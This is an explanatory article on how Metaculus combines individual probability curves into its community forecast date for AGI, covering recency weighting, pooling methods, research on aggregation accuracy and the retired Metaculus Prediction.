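# How Metaculus turns individual forecasts into a community AGI date

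## What a Metaculus AGI date is made from

In early December 2026, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an estimate of 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Metaculus is an online forecasting site, and this is one of its two main questions on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that can handle most of the intellectual work people can. Each forecaster spreads probability over a long range of dates instead of entering a single date, and Metaculus computes the published date from those spreads. It is quite possible that none of the forecasters predicted 15 April 2030 itself.

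The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, according to its *FAQ*. Anyone can sign up and forecast. Once a question's outcome is clear, Metaculus scores everyone who took part, so each forecaster builds a track record over many questions. *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company's own account of its method, lists the AGI question among the site's most cited questions.

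Metaculus collects probabilities directly from its users, so someone has to decide how to combine them into one number, and different methods give different dates. People often take Metaculus for a prediction market, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, an entry on a reference site about AI risk, describes the AGI question as one. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus has no shares or price.

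### The two questions

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, and as of February 2025 its closing date was 24 December 2199.

The general AI question sets harder tests than the weakly general one. It requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it, assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on a broad exam of expert knowledge, and solve at least 90% of a set of coding problems on the first attempt. These criteria come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the question and of a blog post about it. The difference in tests affects the forecast date, which Metaculus listed in June 2026 as 23 June 2028 for the weakly general question and February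 2033 for the general one.

On both questions, forecasters predict the date on which a system meets the criteria. Metaculus may not rule that a system has met them until later, because it waits for conclusive evidence.

### What a forecaster enters

On the question's page, the forecaster sees a hump above a line of dates. Metaculus explains that one slider moves the peak and others change the shape. The hump is a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal curve but with somewhat fatter tails. If one hump is too simple, the forecaster can add more, up to five, and set their relative weights.

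In its textbook form a logistic distribution has a centre *m* and a width *s*, and the probability it puts on the event happening before date *t* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/*s*)).

With several humps, the forecaster's probability for "before *t*" is the weighted average of these values, one from each hump.

Take an invented forecaster who thinks that present methods will probably produce AGI within several years and that, if they don't, it will take a couple of decades more. She gives 70% of the weight to a narrow hump centred on the start of 2032, with a width of one year, and 30% to a broader one centred on the start of 2050, with a width of four years. Four terms describe the result:

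- **Density** is the height of her curve, the probability per unit of time. Hers is about 18% a year at the start of 2032 and about 2% a year at the start of 2050.
- **Cumulative probability** is the area under the curve up to a given date, which is to say the chance that AGI has arrived by then. Hers is 35% at the start of 2032 and 72% at the start of 2040.
- The **median** is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Hers is in November 2032.
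- The **quartiles** are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. Hers are in May 2031 and July 2043.

She chose none of these last three dates. Her median falls more than ten months after the peak of her main hump because the second hump holds 30% of the probability, which moves the halfway point later. Her upper quartile falls in a year when her density is only about 1%, far below either peak. So even with a single forecaster, a computer calculates the median from the curve, and it need not be a date she finds especially likely.

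Metaculus stores the forecast as a cumulative curve, which by default consists of 201 values spread across the question's range, according to its documentation for programmers. Each value has to be slightly higher than the one before, and no step may exceed 20 percentage points. The range of the weakly general question runs from March 2020 to 2200, so 201 evenly spaced points would be about eleven months apart. Metaculus can also space the points unevenly, in which case the gaps near the present may be shorter. Either way, there are far too few points for each day to have its own, so the "15" in 15 April 2030 has to come from interpolation between neighbouring points and is not a precise estimate.

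Each bound of the range is either open or closed. Forecasters can put probability beyond an open bound but not a closed one, and both AGI questions have an open upper bound. In February 2025, Metaculus showed the combined forecast on the general AI question with 1.7% of its probability after 25 December 2199. That 1.7% covers both later dates and the possibility that the event never happens, because a date question has no separate answer for "never".

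The weakly general question is also open at the lower end. In July 2025 Metaculus showed 0.1% of the probability before March 2020 and 1.5% after 2200. The 0.1% is probably there because the rules in Metaculus' documentation require every forecast to leave at least 0.1% outside each open bound, not because forecasters saw a real chance that someone had announced such a system more than five years earlier. The same rule makes a small part of the probability after 2200 compulsory. This has little effect on the median.

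### From 1,900 curves to one date

A *standing forecast* is the latest curve a forecaster has submitted on a question. It counts until the forecaster replaces or withdraws it, though a newer feature, auto-withdrawal, can remove it after a set time. Forecasters don't have to reconfirm their forecasts, so the figure of 1,900 forecasters doesn't show how many of them have looked at the question in the past year.

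To turn the standing forecasts into a date, Metaculus has to decide which forecasts count, how much weight each one gets, how to combine the curves, and which number to display.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the first three. Suppose only three people have forecast. One, who forecast last week, gives an 80% probability that AGI arrives before 1 January 2031. Another, who forecast in 2024, gives 40%. The third made a forecast in 2021 that gives 10%, and never updated it. The plain average is 43%, which is under one half, so the median date of the combined curve falls after 1 January 2031.

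The median date can move even if none of the three people changes their forecast. Dropping the 2021 forecast, on the grounds that its author has probably lost interest, raises the average to 60% and moves the median date to before 1 January 2031. Keeping all three but giving newer forecasts more weight can have the same effect. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 from oldest to newest (these are made up and are not Metaculus's own), the average is 59%, and the median date is still before 1 January 2031. Weighting the three equally and taking the middle value instead of the average gives 40%, which puts the median date after 1 January 2031 again.

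With 1,900 forecasters no single person matters this much. A large group of old forecasts can, though, if it leans the same way.

Metaculus counts only the most recent forecast from each person, so updating often doesn't give anyone extra entries. It leaves out forecasts by bots unless a user asks to include them. When a forecaster withdraws, Metaculus stops counting their forecast but doesn't change the aggregate's past values.

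Metaculus has used two main methods to weight and combine forecasts. The Community Prediction, its standard public aggregate, gives more weight to newer forecasts, using a formula based on their order from oldest to newest. The Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus retired in November 2024, calibrated forecasters (roughly, it corrected for habits such as overconfidence) and weighted them by their track record.

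Readers can still look up the old Metaculus Prediction in the Aggregation Explorer, a Metaculus tool that shows a question's forecasts combined by different methods. The main page doesn't let them choose a method. In February 2025 the general AI page labelled its date "Community Prediction". By December 2026 the label was "Current estimate", which makes it even less clear to a newcomer where the number comes from. Metaculus had retired its other aggregate by then, so the 15 April 2030 date is almost certainly the Community Prediction.

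The last choice is which number to show. For these questions, Metaculus leads with the median of the combined curve. Leading with the peak, or with the probability of AGI before 2030, would give a different impression of the same forecasts. Metaculus sometimes adds the quartiles in brackets. Its June 2026 listing gave the general AI date as February 2033, with quartiles of 20 March 2029 and June 2041. The middle half of the probability lies between those two dates, so the combined forecast gave an even chance that the true date would fall outside them.

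The two dates in brackets are the quartiles of the single combined curve, so a quarter of forecasters do not necessarily expect AGI before the first date, or a quarter after the second. Alvin Ånestrand seems to have read them that way in a February 2025 post, of which Longterm Wiki has a copy. He described a range from 28 December 2026 to 27 March 2039 as the quartiles of "the individual predictions". The combined curve can be wide because forecasters disagree with one another or because most of them are unsure, and the dates in brackets would look the same in both cases.

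## How the Community Prediction weights newer forecasts

The Community Prediction gives most of its weight to the small group of people who forecast most recently. On a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 59 hold half of the total weight, and the oldest 950 together hold about two millionths of it. The date on the general AI page is therefore close to the view of the last few hundred people who forecast there, and the other 1,600 have little effect on it.

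### The formula

Metaculus wants the aggregate to respond when many forecasters change their minds, but to stay fairly steady when a few outliers turn up. It computes the weights like this:

1. Keep each forecaster's latest forecast and drop the earlier ones.
2. Number the forecasts from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1 and the newest is *N*.
3. Give forecast number *n* a weight in proportion to e^√*n*, where e is about 2.718.
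4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 100%.

Only after this does Metaculus combine the weighted forecasts into one, which on a date question means combining whole curves.

The three invented forecasters from earlier gave AGI a 10%, 40% and 80% chance of arriving before 1 January 2031, in order from the oldest forecast to the newest. Their raw weights are e^√1, e^√2 and e^√3, or about 2.7, 4.1 and 5.7, which are 22%, 33% and 45% of the total. The weighted average is 52%, compared with 43% under equal weights, so the median date moves from after 1 January 2031 to just before it.

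With three forecasts, the weighting favors newer ones mildly, and the oldest gets more than a fifth of the total weight. The preference for newer forecasts becomes much stronger as more people forecast.

Metaculus says that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them have to predict or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially. This follows from the square root in the exponent. Going *k* places down from the top of the list lowers that square root by

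√*N* − √(*N* − *k*) ≈ *k* / (2√*N*),

as long as *k* is small compared with *N*. A forecast *k* places below the newest therefore has about e^(−*k*/(2√*N*)) times the newest one's weight. Adding up the weights from the top gives the newest *k* forecasts a combined share of roughly

1 − e^(−*k*/(2√*N*)).

If *k* equals √*N*, the exponent is −½ for any crowd size, so the share is 39%. The share reaches half when *k* is about 1.39 times √*N*. Metaculus doesn't define "substantially", but a group with 39% of the weight can move an aggregate if it disagrees with everyone else.

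The number of new forecasts needed to move the Community Prediction grows with the square root of the number of forecasters, so a crowd 100 times as large takes ten times as many. This is a compromise between two alternatives. If the weight fell by a fixed percentage for each place down the list, the same ten newcomers could swing the prediction on a question with 50 forecasters or 5,000. With equal weights, the number of newcomers needed would grow in proportion to the crowd, and a very popular question would hardly respond to news.

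### The sums for 1,900 forecasters

The square root of 1,900 is about 43.6, so by Metaculus's rule of thumb 44 forecasts should be enough to matter. The approximation above is slightly off at this size. Adding up the actual weights gives these shares:

| Newest forecasts | Share of all forecasts | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 44 | 2.3% | 40% |
| 59 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.3% | 70% |
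| 190 | 10% | 90% |
| 300 | 16% | 97% |
| 950 | 50% | 99.9998% |

Anyone can check these figures in a spreadsheet, or by using 2(√*N* − 1)e^√*N* as a close approximation to the sum of the weights from 1 to *N*.

The roughly 260 forecasters with the newest forecasts have more weight than they would in a plain average, and the other 1,640 have less. The newest forecast alone has several thousand times the combined weight of the oldest 950.

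Suppose 1,856 people each give a 40% chance of AGI before 2031, and then 44 more people each give 65%. With equal weights, the newer forecasts raise the average only from 40% to 40.6%. With Metaculus's weights, which favor newer forecasts, the average rises to just over 50%, which moves the median date to before 2031.

Weighting newer forecasts more heavily adds random noise, making the average about as noisy as a plain average of 170 independent forecasts. Metaculus gives up most of the steadying effect of a crowd of 1,900 to get a more current number, though 170 forecasts is still a reasonable sample.

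On a question with 298 standing forecasts, the newest 22 hold half of the weight, to within 1%. Those 22 are 7% of the forecasters, compared with 3% on the larger question. The newest tenth hold 61% of the weight, down from 90% on the larger question, and the older half hold about 0.4%, up from two millionths.

The *N* in the formula is the number of standing forecasts, which may be smaller than the number of forecasters shown on a question's page because that count may include people who have withdrawn. If only 1,000 of the 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question were standing, the newest 42 would hold half of the weight instead of the newest 59. Because this number depends on the square root of *N*, even a big error in *N* would still leave a small group of the newest forecasts with half of the weight.

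### What counts as new

A forecast in the Community Prediction loses weight when other people forecast after it. If nobody does, it keeps its weight for as long as it stands. Metaculus has called this aggregation "time-weighted", which is a loose description because the formula contains no dates.

The newest 59 forecasts can therefore cover very different stretches of time. If a new AI model brought 20 people a day to the question, 59 forecasts would come in within three days. If the question received only three forecasts a week, they would take about 20 weeks. The general AI question has drawn 1,900 forecasters since August 2020, an average of about 25 a month. At that rate, newcomers alone would fill the newest 59 places in a little over two months and the newest 300 in a year. Updates by existing forecasters shorten both periods, but we can't tell by how much from the number of forecasters.

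Weighting by order makes some sense if people forecast when there is news. A burst of forecasts after an important result then quickly reduces the weight of older ones, while the older ones keep their weight when little has happened. It works less well if people forecast for other reasons. A popular article about AGI could lead a hundred people to forecast without containing anything new, and their forecasts would get 70% of the weight. And if the evidence changes gradually but nobody updates their forecast, the aggregate stays where it was.

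Metaculus lets forecasters "reaffirm" a forecast by submitting the same values again. A reaffirmed forecast counts as new and gets a new forecast's weight, so two people with identical curves can have very different influence if only one of them has reaffirmed recently.

However, the rest of the crowd moves down the ranking only when different people update. When someone moves from place 300 to place 1,900, everyone in between drops one place. The order doesn't change if the newest forecaster updates again. Ten forecasters who revise every day mostly trade places with one another, and together they never hold more than about 11% of the weight on a question with this many forecasters.

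### Who has the most influence

The formula gives more weight to newcomers and people who update often. A newcomer to the general AI question starts with 1.2% of the weight. That falls to less than 0.4% after another 100 people have forecast, and to about 0.03%, below an equal share, after 300 have. Forecasters can avoid most of this decline by updating every month, but a careful forecast made in 2021 and never updated keeps losing weight even if it turns out to be right.

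It's not obvious whether newcomers deserve the extra influence. They may know about recent developments that older forecasts don't reflect, but they may also have come because of excitement about AI, which the weighting would then amplify. They can also see the Community Prediction before they forecast. Metaculus hides it for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones, but both AGI questions are years past that stage. A newcomer who copies the current date adds very little information but still gets the full weight of a new forecast.

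In *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, Metaculus employee Nikos Bosse measured how much individual users affect the Community Prediction's accuracy. For each user on each question, he recomputed the prediction without that person and compared the Brier scores (the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better). More than 90% of the contributions changed the score by no more than 2%, but single users sometimes changed it by 5–10%, even on questions with more than a hundred forecasters.

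In Bosse's data, the average contribution improved the Community Prediction even though the average user made it slightly worse, because a small number of prolific users make a large share of the forecasts. Among people who had forecast on at least 100 questions, the typical contribution was helpful. Many of the others had forecast only a few times. This counts slightly against a formula that gives the newest forecast the most weight, even when it comes from a first-time forecaster. The results for regular users are more encouraging, but Bosse didn't separate forecasting on many questions from updating often on one.

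He was surprised by how much a forecast could matter when it only repeated the current Community Prediction. Some such forecasts changed the score by more than 10%. He attributes this to the aggregate becoming "sticky", meaning that later forecasts have more trouble moving it. On yes-or-no questions, the aggregate he studied is a weighted median, the value with half of the weight on either side, and a new forecast placed exactly there holds it in place.

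A weighted median can also jump. In an extreme case, 298 people all forecast 80%, then news arrives and they start changing to 10% one by one. The median stays at 80% through the first 22 updates and falls to 10% on the 23rd. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the jumps are smaller. Bosse called the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy" but found it hard to beat.

### Does the weighting improve accuracy?

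On yes-or-no questions it does, by a fair margin. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared several ways of combining forecasts on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, each with equal weights and with Metaculus's recency weights. These are the Brier scores:

| Way of combining | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
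| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging probabilities does. Extremizing pushes the result further towards 0% or 100%. Sevilla chose the amount of extremizing that worked best in hindsight.

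Recency weights lower the error by 10–12% in every row. They matter more than the choice between a median and a mean. The first three scores in the right-hand column differ by at most 0.006, while recency weighting lowers the error by at least 0.013. Even extremizing with the benefit of hindsight doesn't make up for equal weights, since the best score in the left-hand column, 0.126, is worse than the worst one on the right. For comparison, giving every question a 36% chance, roughly the share that resolved yes, scores 0.230.

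Sevilla adapted the script from one by Simon M, whose own comparison on roughly 850 questions had given the same scores for the median, 0.134 and 0.121. The match is a useful check on the arithmetic but adds little independent evidence, since the two sets of questions must overlap almost completely.

The result comes from questions so different from those about AGI dates that it would be odd to rely on that test alone.

 

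The accuracy scores come from questions with much smaller crowds than the general AI question. In Simon M's set, half of the questions had 78 forecasters or fewer. With 78 forecasts, the newest 11 (14%) hold half of the weight, compared with the newest 3% on the general AI question. The formula therefore discounts far less of the crowd on the tested questions.

The script appears to score the last aggregate before each question closed, when the answer is often nearly known. If a question asks whether a bill will pass by December, a forecast from late November will almost certainly beat one from March. The AGI questions are probably years from an answer, so a recent forecast has a smaller advantage. People who forecast late may also be keener or better forecasters. If so, some of the gain from weighting newer forecasts comes from their skill, and any method that favoured those people would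 show it too.

### Is the aggregate still too slow?

Even with recency weights, old forecasts could make the Community Prediction slow to change. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this worry about a wartime question whose probability fell almost every day for twenty days. If a share price did that, traders would bet on a further fall until the pattern disappeared. On Metaculus, he suggested, people who forecast 80% at the start might still be counted in the average, while only a few newcomers each day forecast 10%.

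*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* used about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to test whether old forecasts slow the Community Prediction down. It measured the correlation between one day's change in the prediction and the next day's. If old forecasts do slow it down, a rise should tend to follow a rise, and the correlation should be positive.

For most questions, the correlation between one day's change and the next was negative, so a rise yesterday made a fall today more likely. The post attributes this to noise: a stray forecast pushes the aggregate up, and the next few bring it back. Questions with more forecasters have less of this noise, and those with the most showed a slight positive correlation, which the author estimated by eye at about 0.1. The author then repeated the analysis over longer gaps, using a regression to estimate the correlation for a question with many forecasters. After two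 days the momentum was gone, and the estimate was slightly negative.

There is little sign of a lag on these questions. A reply to the post also points out that a steady decline can be rational. If you roll a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, the chance of getting at least one zero starts at 65%. Each day without a zero lowers it, to 61%, then 57%, then 52%, and eventually to 0%, even if the forecaster updates without delay. If a zero does come up, the forecast jumps to 100%.

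These findings don't settle the matter for the AGI questions, because the test looks for delays of a day or two. At the general AI question's average pace, a change of opinion could take weeks to work through the newest 59 places. Such a lag would produce a slow drift, and day-to-day noise could easily hide its very small daily steps. The author also doubted that the result held for any particular question.

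### Kairosis: starting from the last change of opinion

The e^√*n* formula lowers the weight of older forecasts on the same schedule whether or not opinion has changed. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) proposes a method that estimates when the pattern of forecasts last shifted and gives most of the weight to forecasts made since then. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the paper in 2025.

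The calculation assumes a one-in-ten chance that something happened to change opinion between any two consecutive forecasts. Before the forecasts are considered, the last change is therefore more likely to be recent than distant. The method then sorts the forecasts into five bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and considers each moment when the last change could have come. A moment scores well if the forecasts before it and the forecasts after it each cluster in a few bins. Bayes' theorem combines these scores with the starting assumption to give a probability for each moment.

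A forecast's weight is the probability that the last change came before it. In an example in the paper, the last change could have come at only three moments, with probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts made before the second moment get almost no weight, those between the second and the third get about 0.96, and those after the third get 1. The final aggregate is a weighted median.

On a real question, whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, the method placed a probable change in early August 2017, when a burst of forecasts came in and opinion shifted upwards. By October, forecasts from after the burst had weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones had less than 0.25. If the August forecasters had agreed with the earlier ones, the method would have been much less likely to place a change there, but e^√*n* weighting would still have reduced the weights of the earlier forecasts.

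Hassoun and colleagues tested kairosis on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, averaging 893 forecasts each. They scored the aggregates at an early, a middle and a late point in each question's lifetime. The kairosis median had a Brier score of 0.137. An unweighted median and a median of the newest 20% of forecasts both scored 0.143. A median with exponentially decaying weights did worst, at 0.151.

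These results seem to conflict with Sevilla's, since two simple ways of favouring recent forecasts brought no gain here. The most likely reason is that the weighting methods differ. The exponential weights fall by 10% with each older forecast, so the newest seven forecasts hold half of the weight however many there are. With 893 forecasts, e^√*n* would spread that half over about 40. Scoring at three points also removes some of the advantage that late forecasts have just before a question closes. Finally, Hassoun and colleagues couldn't tell which forecasts came from the same person, so they used all of them, including ones that forecasters had since replaced.

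The kairosis paper didn't test e^√*n* itself, so we can't tell whether kairosis would beat the Community Prediction. Kairosis clearly beat the unweighted median, but its gain of 0.006 is less than half of what recency weights achieved in Sevilla's comparison. The method also follows the crowd when the crowd is wrong, as it did on four questions in the paper where opinion swung late in the wrong direction.

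*Probabilistic beliefs in forecasting and prediction markets*, a doctoral thesis by Hassoun (2026), presents kairosis as a flexible alternative to fixed recency weights. That flexibility is limited for a question as long-lived as the general AI one, because when the forecasts show no clear change, the weights stay close to the exponential schedule the method started from, which is steeper than Metaculus's. Kairosis also takes more computation, because it has to reconsider every possible moment of change as forecasts come in. Hassoun suggests that larger systems may need a version that updates the weights instead of recomputing them.

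The test most similar to a date question used more than 200 Metaculus questions with numerical answers. Kairosis again beat the unweighted median, by about 4% on the paper's measure of skill, but the margin was only about one and a half times its standard deviation. Using only the newest 20% of forecasts did much worse than using them all. This test used single-number forecasts rather than the full probability curves that forecasters submit on the AGI questions.

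## How many date distributions become one median

On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gives Metaculus one number, and the Community Prediction is the recency-weighted median of those numbers. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis of yes-or-no questions, uses this definition.

On a date question, each forecaster submits a whole curve, so it's less obvious what the median of 1,900 curves is. According to older Metaculus documentation, Metaculus first combined the weighted forecasts into a "weighted community distribution function" and then took the median of that curve.

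The usual way to do the first step is to average the cumulative probabilities. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is the chance that forecaster *i* gives to AGI arriving before date *t*, and *wᵢ* is that forecaster's recency weight, the pooled distribution is

*F*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢFᵢ*(*t*) / Σ *wᵢ*,

and the reported date is the *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.5. Since Metaculus stores each curve as 201 values, this comes to 201 weighted averages and some interpolation. Statisticians call the method a linear opinion pool. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, a set of lecture notes, treats it as the ordinary meaning of "mean" when the forecasts are distributions.

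### What Metaculus does now

Metaculus no longer explains this step in its public documentation. Its current FAQ explains how it weights forecasts before aggregating them, but not how it aggregates curves. The *Scores FAQ* calls the Community Prediction "a time-weighted median of all forecasters", without distinguishing between question types. The documentation for programmers describes the stored aggregate for a date question as a full cumulative curve with a median attached, which fits the older description but doesn't prove that the curve is an average.

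Metaculus could instead treat each date as a separate yes-or-no question and take the weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities for that date. That would also produce a cumulative curve. Its median would be the weighted median of the forecasters' own median dates, because the curve would reach 50% when forecasters with half the total weight had reached 50% on their own curves.

The formula above is the older documented method and probably the current one, but the public documentation doesn't confirm that it is still used. Someone could check the website's code, which Metaculus publishes, although the code's introductory page doesn't cover aggregation. They could also download a question's data, which include individual and aggregated forecasts, then average the individual curves and see whether the result matches the aggregate.

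### Three forecasters and three dates

The choice matters even with very few people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have equal weight, and each spreads probability evenly over a range of dates:

- Ana expects AGI between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031.
- Ben expects it between 2026 and 2046.
- Carla has little idea and spreads her probability from 2026 to 2126.

Their own medians are 2029, 2036 and 2076. Here are three ways to get one date from them:

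| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Median of the pooled distribution | 2034.3 |
| Median of the three medians | 2036.0 |
| Mean of the three medians | 2047.0 |

The pooled median is 2034.3, or about the start of May 2034, because the three probabilities average 50% by then. Ana's is 100%, Ben's is 42% and Carla's is 8%.

The median of the medians is later because it uses only the order of the three dates. Ana's date is before Ben's and Carla's is after it, so the two cancel out however sure either of them is. The pooled curve also depends on how sure they are. At the start of 2036, Ana is at 100%, Ben at 50% and Carla at 10%. The average is 53%, so the pooled curve has already passed its median. The same tends to happen on a real question if people with early dates are more certain than people with late ones, but the combined curve alone doesn't show whether they are.

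The mean of the medians is the latest of the three because it depends on how late Carla's median of 2076 is. If she moved her median 30 years later, the mean would move ten years later.

Carla's forecast also affects the pooled date, even though it is vague. Without it, the date would be 2030.2, four years earlier. A vague forecast leaves the pooled date unchanged only if it puts half its probability on each side of that date, and Carla's puts most of it on the later side. The AGI questions encourage such forecasts because their ranges run to about 2200. Someone who spreads probability evenly from 2026 to 2200 gives AGI only about a 4% chance of arriving before February 2033, the date Metaculus listed for the general AI question in June 2026. That forecaster may only mean to express uncertainty, but the forecast has almost the same effect on the date as one that AGI will never arrive.

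### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities at each date. Another method averages the dates at which their cumulative curves reach a given probability, which are called quantiles. Ana's curve reaches 25% in 2028, Ben's in 2031 and Carla's in 2051, so the combined curve reaches 25% at the average of these dates, 2036.7. Repeating this for every percentage gives a complete distribution. On a graph of the cumulative curves, this method averages horizontally, while the linear pool averages vertically.

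| Cumulative probability | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027.8 | 2030.5 |
| 25% | 2029.2 | 2036.7 |
| 50% | 2034.3 | 2047.0 |
| 75% | 2051.0 | 2057.3 |
| 90% | 2096.0 | 2063.5 |

Both distributions have a mean of 2047, but averaging probabilities gives a much wider spread than averaging quantiles. The middle 80% of the probability covers 68 years instead of 33, and the standard deviation is 27 years instead of 12.

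This holds in general. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between people makes the pooled curve wider. When we average quantiles, disagreement about the mean doesn't widen the result, and the standard deviation cannot exceed the average of the individual ones. If three people were each certain of a different year, the quantile average would put all the probability on a single year.

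The better method depends on why people disagree. If they share roughly the same view and differ because of small errors in placing the curve, the extra width is noise, and averaging quantiles removes it. If they have different theories of how AI will develop, the disagreement is real uncertainty and should stay in the combined forecast. In the example, averaging quantiles leaves no chance of AGI arriving after September 2067, although Carla gives that a 58% chance and the linear pool gives it 19%.

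Both methods have a weakness when forecasters split into two camps. Suppose half are sure AGI will arrive in 2028–2032 and the other half are sure it will arrive in 2058–2062. The quantile average puts all the probability in 2043–2047, when nobody expects AGI. The linear pool keeps both ranges, but its cumulative probability stays at 50% from 2032 to 2058, so any date in those 26 years is a median. One more forecaster would move the median to just before 2032 or just after 2058, depending on which camp they joined.

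Averaging probabilities also has a practical advantage for the AGI questions. Someone who gives a 60% chance that AGI comes after 2200, or never, has no median date within the range, and Metaculus doesn't collect the shape of a forecast outside it, so there is no date to include in a quantile average. A linear pool uses only the person's probability for each date before 2200, which is always available.

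### Is the pooled curve too wide?

A linear pool can be too wide even when the disagreement is real. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then sees separate evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had both pieces of evidence could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, which is 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of differing forecasts is underconfident if the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

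It's unclear how much this matters on Metaculus. Forecasters there read much of the same news and can see the Community Prediction, so they have less separate evidence to combine. Some are also overconfident, and a wider pooled curve helps correct for that.

Extremizing, the usual remedy, wouldn't change the headline date. It multiplies the log-odds by some factor, and the log-odds of 50% are zero, so the curve would still cross 50% on the same date. The quartiles and other percentiles would move closer to that date.

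Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would change the result. This method beat the plain mean and the median in Sevilla's tests on yes-or-no questions. Applied at each date to Ana, Ben and Carla's forecasts, it gives a median in December 2030, more than three years earlier than the linear pool's. This is because Ana is certain AGI will come before 2031, and the log-odds of a certainty are infinite, so the other two forecasts can't offset hers. Metaculus doesn't allow complete certainty, but even if Ana gave only a 99% chance of AGI before 2031, the combined probability would be above 50%. On a date question, averaging log-odds can therefore give a lot of influence to people with very narrow curves, and the tests on yes-or-no questions don't show whether that influence would be justified.

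### Does the median ignore extreme views?

A common complaint is that medians hide what the outliers think. *Metaculus and medians* gives the example of a 2022 question on the number of monkeypox infections that year. The headline number was about 248,000, the median of the combined curve. The same curve gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections, and *Metaculus and medians* calculates a mean of 1.73 million, seven times the median. Someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines would care about the mean, since an outbreak 20 times the size of the median would do far more harm.

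The complaint is right about infections, but the mean is very sensitive to the highest values. The author first left out the top 5% of the curve. Including values up to the 99th percentile raised the mean to 4.7 million, and the author doubted that many forecasters had thought about that part of the curve. The author also concedes that joke answers from a few people, each 100 times too high, could make the mean five times the sincere consensus.

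A mean works even less well for AGI dates. A commenter called using one for the weakly general AI question silly, and the author agreed that the median matters much more for dates, but still cared about the tails. A mean would also require choosing a date for the 1.7% of the probability that lay beyond the general AI question's range in February 2025. Choosing the year 3000 instead of 2300 would make the mean 12 years later.

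People with extreme views enter the pooled curve with their full weight, but how extreme they are has little effect on the pooled median. If Carla stretched her range to 2226, her own median would move 50 years later, but the pooled date would move only nine months, to 2035.1. If she decided that AGI would never arrive, the pooled date would be 2036.0, the latest she could make it.

This limit protects the date from trolls. If the newest of 1,900 forecasters, with 1.2% of the weight, says "never", the pooled probability at the old median date drops from 50% to about 49.4%. In June 2026 the quartiles were March 2029 and June 2041, which suggests the pooled curve rises by 3–6 percentage points a year around its median. The troll would therefore delay the date by roughly five to ten weeks.

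A group could distort the date far more. The newest 44 forecasts hold 40% of the weight. If all 44 said "never" and the other forecasts kept the June 2026 shape, the pooled curve would reach 50% only where the others reach 83%, which is later than June 2041. If all 44 said AGI was about to arrive, the date would be earlier than March 2029. If 59 people said "never", there would be no median date within the range. A weighted median of individual medians would also break down once the group had half of the weight. Because recent forecasts get more weight, only 3% of the forecasters are needed to overcome the median's resistance to outliers.

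Trolls risk a bad score. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, a flat forecast scores 0 and the worst possible score on a date question is −230. But trolls would lose points, not money, and the AGI questions won't produce final scores until they resolve.

*Metaculus and medians* also raises the opposite worry, about an outlier who is right. Someone who knows a lot can make a bigger bet in a market, but on Metaculus their forecast gets the same weight as an equally recent one from somebody making things up. A narrow curve helps a little, because it puts nearly all of the forecaster's weight on one side of the pooled date, as Ana's does. But uninformed forecasters can draw narrow curves too, and the Community Prediction doesn't give extra weight to forecasters who have been right before.

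## The Metaculus Prediction and its retirement

Metaculus launched a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, in June 2017, kept refining it, and retired it in November 2024. Unlike the Community Prediction, it gave more weight to forecasters with better track records. It also calibrated each forecaster's predictions and made the combined forecast more extreme. It was usually a little more accurate than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions, but slightly less accurate on AI questions that ask for a date or a number.

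### What Metaculus disclosed

In its FAQ, Metaculus mentions "a sophisticated model to calibrate and weight each user" but gives no formula. For example, if a user's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, the model can calibrate her next 90% forecast by treating it as 80%. In a post about its AI forecasts, Metaculus said it also extremized the aggregate to compensate for systematic biases in human judgment.

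The weights came from a reputation score, which Nikos Bosse has described in outline. Each time a question resolves, Metaculus compares a forecaster's points with those of the other participants, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The forecaster's reputation is an average of these results over time. New forecasters start at −0.5, just below the mean.

This score reflected timing as well as skill. People who joined a question late usually earned fewer points on it, because their forecasts had stood for less time. If the average participant gained points, a good forecast in the last week could lower someone's reputation. Neither AGI question has resolved, so every forecaster's weight on them had to come from questions on other subjects, such as elections or epidemics.

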